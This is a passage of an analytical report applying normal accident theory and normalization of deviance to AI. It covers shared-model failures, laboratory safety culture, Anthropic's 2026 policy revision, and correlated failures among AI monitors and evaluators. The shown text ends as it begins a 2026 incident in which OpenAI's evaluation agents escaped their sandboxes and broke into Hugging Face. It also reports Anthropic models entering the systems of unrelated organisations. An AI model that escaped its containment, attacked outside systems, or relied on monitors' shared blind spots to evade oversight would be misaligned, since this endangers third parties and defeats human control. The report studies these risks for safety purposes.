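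*A Stable Nuclear Future?* distinguishes two ways a conflict can escalate without anyone wanting it to. In accidental escalation, a state's forces do something the state never intended, for example because of a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but doesn't realise it has crossed a line the other side considers vital. A flash war could involve both, if a malfunction started the exchange and each government's deliberate response then crossed such a line without its knowing.

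Flash war remains a hypothesis. Scharre acknowledged in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* says that past military accidents had often raised tensions but had not led to escalation. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* objects that common fears about such weapons overlook the larger process through which militaries decide to use force, and it rates the risk that these concerns will lead to civilian casualties or friendly fire as low. This objection is stronger for a single faulty weapon than for a flash war, because each military's process controls only its own side. The process also takes time, and commanders may cut it short if they think the enemy's machines will act first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that automation could also help, because processing warnings faster could leave leaders more time to decide in a crisis.

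### Many agents, few models

Civilian AI agents could also interact in harmful ways. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this with two imagined settings. In the first, agents trade electricity on a smart grid. They may copy one another and make prices swing, settle on high prices without ever agreeing to, or produce chaotic price movements because different kinds of agent respond to each other. In the second, which concerns social welfare, agents end up giving people an implicit social score. These scenarios identify possible risks but do not show how likely they are. Some of the risks would not be accidents in Perrow's sense, because if agents kept prices high for years, for example, people would have time to notice and step in.

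Another danger arises when many users depend on the same few models. Perrow calls this common-mode failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a cause or a dependency. Scharre illustrates it with the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators in 2011. The generators failed together because they stood on low ground behind the same flood walls.

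Suppose ten ticket companies each use a different model, and each model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten companies fail on the same day is 1/100 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1 in 100. Both cases average one company failure every ten days, but with a shared model the failures happen together, so customers can't switch to another company. The companies lose this slack, which none of them would have listed among its own safeguards.

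Using a variety of models would reduce this danger, but it would not prevent a flash crash. The trading programs involved in the 2010 crash belonged to different firms and followed different rules, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once.

### How far does the comparison go?

AI agents could reproduce the feedback loop of 2010 wherever they respond to each other's actions without a person in between. For example, if two shops used agents to set prices and a third company's agent bought whatever was cheap, one mistaken discount could empty a warehouse before anyone arrived at work. No agent would need to malfunction after the first mistake, and each owner would see only part of it.

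In most settings, agents are less tightly connected than traders. Every trader in the E-mini responds to the same price on the same exchange, and the fastest programs do so within milliseconds. Agents take seconds or minutes over a task and often communicate through emails, files and websites, where a person may notice something odd. Agents are also more flexible than the programs Scharre had in mind, which could not deviate from their instructions. An agent built on a language model might question a senseless order. But this flexibility also makes agents harder to predict, and they can make plans together, as many did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

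Financial losses are also often easier to reverse. Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices, and most prices recovered within the hour. A deleted database may have no backup, and nobody can undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

Circuit breakers in markets suggest one practical way to add slack. They act on a visible symptom, such as a sudden fall in price, so nobody has to understand the fault first. A company could pause its agents when they spend too much, send too many messages or change too many files in a minute. Choosing the threshold would be harder than in a market, because a busy agent may just be doing its job, and a single command may do harm without crossing it.

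It is less clear who could pause agents that belong to different companies. The CME could stop E-mini trading because it all took place on one exchange, but shares kept falling in markets that the pause did not reach. Agents on the open internet are more like those share markets. A developer whose model runs many of these agents could stop them all, but hospitals, shops and banks that relied on the model would lose it at the same time.

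## Are AI laboratories organised in ways that invite accidents?

Slack costs money, because a company gets less done when it keeps a separate test database, delays a release for another week of testing or has staff read every change an agent makes. So the amount of slack in an AI system depends partly on what its owner wants. Maas expected these incentives to make AI systems more prone to accidents than their design alone would. Other researchers have since compared frontier laboratories with the organisations behind three disasters: the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

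### Goals other than safety

Maas pointed out that people who train and run AI systems also have to meet deadlines and deliver performance. A programmer working towards a release date may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks trivial. Companies may also keep incidents from one another, because the details could reveal how they built a model. He added that competition could push organisations into using relatively untested systems, even when their leaders are committed to safety.

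He offered no data for these claims, and he was most worried about military uses. He made an exception for fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone wants the technology to be reliable and rivals may share lessons. Frontier laboratories fall between these two cases. They compete for the same customers, but a serious accident at one could reduce public trust in all of them.

More recent work supports Maas on reporting. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main concerns the late detection of incidents and the difficulty of giving companies a reason to disclose them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for frontier AI like those that hospitals and transport operators have long used. The size of the problem is hard to estimate because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies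 don't disclose.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that organisations can have catastrophes even without competitive pressure. The *Challenger* disaster happened after the space race had largely ended, and Chernobyl was a state project. They think AI developers are in a worse position than nuclear engineers, who have a well-established theory and components that they can test to extremes. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used in training while tidying code. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and a model that was supposed to learn to write uplifting text learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

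By Perrow's definitions this was a component failure, because a single mistake had a consequence that anyone could trace once they saw it. It is evidence that laboratories make ordinary errors and do not always watch for them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose mostly ordinary remedies. They want each laboratory to have a chief risk officer and an audit team that reports to the board, and to assign at least 30 per cent of its research scientists to safety work. They also want companies to make a positive case, before they start training a model, that it will be safe.

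The claim that there was no outside pressure at Chernobyl is doubtful. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the plant postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could have enough power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how hazardous the reactor's condition had become. NASA had no close rival in 1986, but its launch schedule had already slipped several times. If AI companies agreed to stop racing, each would likewise still have its own deadlines, investors and customers.

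### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

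The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had openly recorded erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong.

A run of successes can be very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a seal has a 1 in 25 chance of causing a disaster on each flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.96 to the 24th power, or about 38 per cent, so such a record would be unsurprising even with a seal that dangerous.

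The managers who approved the launch were experienced and believed it was safe. Vaughan's explanation therefore differs from what organisational researchers call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers know they are breaking a safety rule and decide the benefits are worth the risk. She argues that people following normal procedures can gradually stop noticing that they are breaking a rule.

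### Four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to frontier laboratories. They argue that four mechanisms from research on organisational failure are already at work in AI development. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

Production pressure gives people a reason to cut back on safety work that slows them down, and gradually shifts the burden of proof. NASA staff once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues say the same reversal has happened in AI because of competition between companies and between the United States and China. A safety evaluation or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can look like an obstacle if it might delay a release.

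Few people would deny that AI companies are under pressure, but the paper offers little evidence that the burden of proof has shifted in their internal decisions. Three of the four works it cites on this point date from 2014 to 2018. They include a mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which could have described how today's laboratories approve a release.

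**False assurance from prior success** is the mistake of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues see it in the use of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. A model passes its tests, the company releases it, nothing terrible happens, and people become more confident in both the model and the tests. That makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company whose risk officer objects to training a new model. The chief executive replies that the officer said the same thing last time and everything turned out fine.

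At least one company has sometimes resisted this reasoning. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says that in such cases it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the risk is low, as NASA originally did.

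**Structural secrecy** occurs when ordinary divisions of work and chains of reporting keep safety information from the people who could act on it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. Barkett and colleagues' main historical example is Three Mile Island, where they say operators routinely worked around minor faults without reporting them. For AI, they point out that safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information. Their main evidence is the public departure of safety researchers, such as Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders from OpenAI. Several of the researchers who left said their employer was putting products first.

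These departures show serious disagreement, but they don't clearly show structural secrecy. *Challenger* is a clearer example, because the presidential commission that investigated it found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still opposed the launch. Leike, by contrast, was OpenAI's head of alignment and an executive, so the company's leaders may well have heard his concerns and rejected them, a problem that better reporting channels would not solve. Researchers who leave in protest are also more likely to speak publicly than those who are content to stay, so their accounts may not be typical.

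Independent oversight erodes when a regulator becomes too close to the industry it regulates. The 737 MAX is the clearest case. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because this was faster and cheaper and would spare airlines costly simulator training. Its larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

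Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had done much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues compare this with frontier laboratories, which write their own safety policies, carry out most of the evaluations and decide whether they have complied. This is the best supported of their four comparisons, because anyone can read in the published policies who makes the final decision.

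"Erosion" doesn't quite fit AI, though, because AI companies have never had a regulator like the FAA, with independence to lose. Barkett and colleagues make a better case for gradual decline in their argument about expertise. Companies learn to assess frontier models by building them, so outsiders may fall further behind each year.

They also argue that AI is worse off than the earlier cases because it combines mechanisms that had previously appeared separately. But two of those cases, NASA and Boeing, each combined production pressure with false assurance. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the software's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways.

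All three comparisons start from organisations that had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, rail, healthcare and nuclear power. This makes it more likely that AI companies have it too. But if nearly every hazardous industry has it, finding it at a laboratory does little to predict whether that laboratory will have an accident.

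### Is the cause structure or culture?

Writers on AI often cite Perrow and Vaughan together. Both thought that blaming a careless individual was a poor way to explain a disaster, but they disagreed about the cause. Perrow attributed accidents to the structure of the system, where complexity and tight coupling will eventually produce one even if the organisation is well run. Vaughan attributed them to the organisation's culture and the slow change in what its members accept. In a normal accident, nobody foresaw how the failures would combine, whereas engineers at NASA had been recording damage to the dangerous part for years.

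Kroll and colleagues are closer to Vaughan. They call it a misconception that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island came from interactions that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that people knew about the hazards, but that social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. The unheeded Babcock & Wilcox memo supports this view, despite Perrow's point about hindsight. Kroll and colleagues do accept Perrow's point that a system can fail while every component works as intended.

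Three Mile Island probably involved both causes. Barkett and colleagues describe their reading of the accident as complementary to Perrow's. The hot drain pipe fits their reading well, because operators had got used to it. The maintenance tag that hid a warning light fits less well, because nobody had gradually come to accept the light being hidden.

The disagreement affects what counts as evidence about AI. Suppose a laboratory skips a week of testing to beat a competitor and releases a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Commercial pressure helped cause the harm, but Perrow would call this a component failure accident because the link between the missing test and the bad advice is short and easy to follow. Evidence that AI companies are under commercial pressure therefore does not, by itself, support normal accident theory. Much of what went wrong with the 737 MAX was also component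 failure, because one sensor gave a false reading and the software then responded as Boeing had designed it to.

Commercial pressure matters to Perrow's theory when it changes a system's structure, as the commercial appeal of Babcock & Wilcox's tightly coupled reactor suggests. An AI company might similarly let agents deploy code without review so that it could release products faster. To show such a change, researchers would need evidence about permissions, delays and shared components, not just resignations and missed deadlines.

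One organisational argument about AI comes directly from Perrow. Williams and Yampolskiy repeat his claim that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised, and conclude that large organisations will always be prone to normal accidents. Their argument would apply equally to a large charity or government laboratory with no competitors and unlimited time.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that can stop a release and do not report to the managers who want it to go ahead. They would also require written answers to safety objections and an anonymous incident reporting system like the one in American aviation. These measures make sense if staff know about a hazard and the organisation fails to act on it. They would help less with a combination of failures that nobody had imagined. For that, Perrow would want a simpler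 system or looser coupling.

### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little. A drift towards disaster can be fully documented only after the disaster, because until then each decision looks reasonable to the people making it. Departing researchers, revised safety policies and models that behave worse in use than in tests are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

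The comparison with older industries has other limits. NASA's engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but AI researchers may not agree on whether a model's odd answer is an anomaly. Frontier laboratories are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their models could fail, and some make safety part of their commercial image. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the underlying structures stay the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

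Without a further test, that reply would make the paper's claim very hard to refute, because a laboratory would count as drifting whether it ignored risk or discussed it constantly. The paper therefore suggests studying how companies' safety policies change over time, but does not carry out the study. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and should strengthen or qualify the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors' conduct should become more entrenched.

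Whether a change counts as learning depends on its direction as well as its timing. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. This revision followed new safety information, but it was not learning. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

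### Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The original policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), once a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

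The main changes, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the policy itself describe them, point in both directions.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 | Prediction it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, with an exception if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | Normalization |
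| Protection against theft of models by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry | Normalization |
| Automated AI research | An early threshold, at the work of an entry-level researcher, and a later one | Only the later threshold | Normalization |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force | Neither |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | A new risk category | Learning |
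| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | An added report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models | Learning |

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, and even a long laboratory trial on biological risk had given unclear results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

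Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports another remark to TIME, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

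The revision looks more like normalization than learning, because only the first of the three reasons is new safety information, and it concerns how hard the risk is to measure, not how large it is. The other two depend on what governments and competitors do.

One clause in Anthropic's policy has also become more entrenched, which is what Barkett and colleagues said normalization would produce. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made competitors' conduct part of the policy's basic structure.

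Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund accept this, but say Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the revision to justify weakening their own policies, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The new policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information.

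Their overall view was more positive than their first reaction. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that incentive may make its reports more honest, which would be a safety benefit even though competition prompted much of the change.

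The revision also differs from what happened at NASA in a way that the proposed test would miss. Vaughan described people who no longer recognised a danger. Anthropic published its reasons and promises to disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A company that says a risk is high and goes ahead anyway is making a deliberate trade-off. That may be the wrong decision, but it is closer to the calculation that Vaughan contrasted with normalization. It could become normalization later if such warnings appeared in report after report and readers stopped paying attention to them.

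The test would be hard to apply to a longer series of revisions for two reasons. The first is that companies respond to events they expect as well as to events that have happened. Anthropic's policy says the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so a researcher looking for the competitor's move that triggered the revision might not find one.

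The second difficulty is that rivals are releasing new models every few weeks, so almost any policy revision will come soon after a release. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy up to July 2026, five of them since February. Researchers would need to decide in advance how soon after a release a revision must come to count as a response, and then check whether revisions that weaken a policy follow competitors' releases more often than revisions that strengthen it.

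Researchers would also need to judge which revisions weaken the rules, which is not always obvious. In 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing. A researcher could accurately record the change as either a looser rule or a lesson from experience.

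## Do extra safeguards make accidents less likely?

People usually respond to a dangerous system by adding safeguards. An AI company might filter the requests that reach a model, run a second program to monitor the model, and test the model with an automatic evaluator before release. Perrow doubted that adding safeguards always helps, arguing that a safety device can itself cause accidents because it adds parts to the system, can hide faults and may encourage people to take more risks.

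### How a safeguard can backfire

The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was itself a safeguard, which the plant had installed after an earlier failure of the same valve. Williams and Yampolskiy also mention two pressure gauges whose conflicting readings added to the confusion during the accident. They expect similar trouble from programs that explain why an AI system has failed, because a system that reports only a malfunction may be easier to repair than one that gives a misleading reason. They still think explanations can be worth the added complexity. In one study they cite, a simulated household robot explained its failures correctly about 90 per cent of the time, which helped inexperienced users fix them.

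Maas applied Perrow's argument to the safety features of AI systems, such as software that monitors its own performance and tripwires that respond to forbidden behaviour. These features can fail unnoticed, and they can make it harder to find which part has failed. Suppose the ticket company adds a program that reverses recent database changes when customers start seeing errors. On the day of the accident, the program restores the old column name just as the engineer reverses the new payment code. The errors stop, she concludes that the payment code caused them, and nobody looks for the stray password.

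Maas also cites research on risk homeostasis, the theory that people who feel safer take more risks, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. He gives no evidence that AI developers do this. It is plausible, though, because companies often add a safeguard to make a riskier use acceptable. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has a second model check risky actions so the agent can stop asking the user for permission.

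### More guards, less security?

The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in the control of nuclear weapons. His 1993 book on American nuclear forces, which Maas cites, covers a network of early-warning systems, command posts and bombers on airborne alert. The bombers were a kind of backup, because a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. But the network's parts were so closely linked that small technical faults and operators' mistakes could spread quickly and cause serious false alarms.

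After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, such as a corrupt guard who helps thieves get past all the others. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance of having at least one corrupt guard is about 1 per cent in a force of ten and about 10 per cent in a force of a hundred. The second is social shirking, where each guard is less alert because others are also watching. The third is overcompensation, where managers who feel well protected accept more danger.

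Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as guards were added. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates at real facilities. Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied the same argument to Pakistan, where a second nuclear arsenal outside the normal depots might have created new dangers.

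AI companies could have all three problems. Shirking is perhaps the easiest to imagine, because the team that builds a filter may tolerate more misses if it expects the monitoring team to catch them.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose 10,000 dangerous events reach three safeguards, any one of which can stop an event, and each safeguard misses 10 per cent of events. If the safeguards fail independently, the first misses 1,000 events, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses 10 of those, so all three miss 0.1 per cent of the original events.

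Now suppose that one tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that all three share. Each still misses 1,000 events, but 100 of these are the same for all three. Of the other 9,900 events, each safeguard misses 900, or one in eleven, so all three miss about 7. In total, about 107 events get past all three safeguards, a joint miss rate of about 1.07 per cent, which is roughly ten times higher than before. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this increase.

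Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, which is 0.1 here. If *p* is the miss rate of each safeguard and *n* is the number of safeguards, the joint miss rate is:

βp + (1 − βp) × [(1 − β)p ÷ (1 − βp)]ⁿ

The first term does not depend on *n*, so adding similar safeguards cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent. A fourth safeguard would reduce the number of misses only from 107 to about 101.

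The model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard, that all other failures are independent, and that the safeguards are equally reliable. The calculation also assumes that any one safeguard can stop an event. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three AI agents that vote, and counts the system as failing when at least two agents fail. Under that rule, the three safeguards above would miss 2.8 per cent of events if they were independent and about 3.3 per cent with the shared cause. In this example, the voting rule raises the miss rate more than the shared cause does. The rule is also a single point of failure, because adding agents cannot correct a fault in how the system combines their answers.

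Letting any one safeguard stop an action also causes more false alarms. If three safeguards each wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they stop about 14 per cent. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss them.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They look for components the two share, such as the underlying model, training data, tools and hosting. They acknowledge that their model treats auditors with no shared components as independent, which is probably too optimistic. In an older experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained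 this by noting that some inputs are hard for everyone.

AI companies often rely on several layers of protection, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. This could undermine several techniques at once, even if they share no software.

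### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Filters, monitors and evaluators can be built on similar models or trained on similar data, so they may fail in the same cases. Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies does less to make their failures independent than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so 42 per cent of the time in a dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, and 60 per cent of the time in one of 71 models and 14,042 questions. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given about 13 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

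*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The study compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models judge one another fairly. Nine models marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Such an evaluator may pass a faulty answer because it would have made the same mistake. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite another study, in which a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent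 votes.

Later work found that models still share wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though less so when the models are very different. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. They measured similarity separately, using a compression program to find patterns shared between the models' answers to open-ended prompts. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale from 0, meaning no more than chance, to 1, the maximum possible. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing very different models might halve the excess, but the study is observational, and they have not tested whether groups chosen this way are more reliable.

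Models also make correlated errors outside general exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

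These figures cannot simply replace beta in the formula. The 60 per cent in Kim and colleagues' study covers only cases where two models are already wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. The Colombian study comes closer. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so all of them failed on 1.6 per cent. If their failures had been independent, and the other 14 models had each been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed on about six questions in a million. Some of the difference may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause every model that answered correctly to be marked wrong.

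Exam results are also an imperfect guide to safeguards. A filter that reads a request and a monitor that reads a list of commands work from different information, so their failures may be less correlated than two models' answers to the same question. The studies give good reason to doubt that AI safeguards are independent, but they do not measure how often a particular filter and monitor miss the same event.

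### The human supervisor

A human reviewer can be a useful extra safeguard because people share no software with the AI system. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a reviewer who repeats an important check as independent in this sense. But a reviewer who approves whatever the monitor has passed adds no protection, because they miss everything the monitor misses. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without question, can lead reviewers to do this. Maas cites the Patriot accidents as a case in which operators approved incorrect requests out of habit.

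Supervising automation can also make people worse at taking over from it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which caused a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. They needed to lower the nose to recover. At one point the two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and the controls were designed so that neither could feel what the other was doing.

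The stall warning made matters worse by discouraging the pilots from lowering the nose, which could have saved them. When the nose was very high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had made a mistake.

American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, someone who is blamed for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. Elish also applies the idea to Three Mile Island and to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety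 driver might face charges. Investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car was off while the software was driving.

Elish does not claim that operators never make mistakes or that every automated system produces a scapegoat. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the software and its manufacturer. The accidents became widely known only after months of investigation, and the technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

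A developer who supervises a coding agent is closer to the pilots' position. If she approves a harmful command, the record will show her decision but may not show that the agent had asked for hundreds of approvals that day. Blaming her would give the company little reason to reduce the number of requests or restrict what the agent can do.

### Which safeguards are worth adding?

Correlated safeguards can still be very useful. In the worked example, one safeguard misses 10 per cent of dangerous events, while three with a shared cause miss about 1 per cent. The number of dangerous events would have to rise more than ninefold to cancel that benefit. Elish criticises how people assign blame, but she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Removing a safeguard can also be dangerous. In the Uber accident, investigators expected that the Volvo's disabled automatic braking system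 would have stopped the car in time.

The greater danger is that a company may treat its safeguards as independent. Suppose it adds two safeguards to its first and believes that the miss rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It then allows a hundred times as much risky work, which raises the number of dangerous events from 10,000 to 1 million, and expects 1,000 to get through, as before. If the true miss rate is 1.07 per cent, about 10,700 get through. Common-mode error and overcompensation have left the company with more accidents than it had with one safeguard.

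Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the safeguards already in use. The beta-factor example shows how much difference this can make.

| Safeguards | Misses per 10,000 dangerous events |
|---|---|
| One that misses 10% | 1,000 |
| Three that miss 10% each and fail independently | 10 |
| Three that miss 10% each, with one tenth of misses shared | 107 |
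| The same three, plus a fourth similar one | 101 |
| The same three, plus an independent one that misses 30% | 32 |

Simple safeguards often suit that last role. A spending limit or a restriction on database access does not depend on a model's judgement, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as a model-based monitor. It also adds few parts, and an engineer can usually see how it works. Such rules cannot detect unsound medical advice or a subtle error in code, so companies will still need more complicated checks for many tasks. But a simple restriction would have prevented the ticket company's accident. If the stray password had given access only to an account without permission to rename columns, the database would have blocked the change, even if the agent, a monitor and the developer had all treated it as a test.

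## Were the AI incidents of 2026 normal accidents?

AI companies test their models' hacking skills before release to learn which safeguards to add. In 2026 several of these tests led to real break-ins. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations that had no part in the tests.

Four questions based on Perrow's definition of a normal accident can be used to test each case. Did several failures combine? Had designers and operators failed to foresee how the failures would interact? Were operators unable to understand what was happening at the time? Did a lack of slack let the failures spread? This test was devised for this report, because Perrow did not set out his definition as a checklist and the investigators were answering other questions.

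### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, the company turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI intended to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They could install software from an internal package store, which OpenAI provided partly so that they would not need the public internet.

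The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives this sequence of events.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
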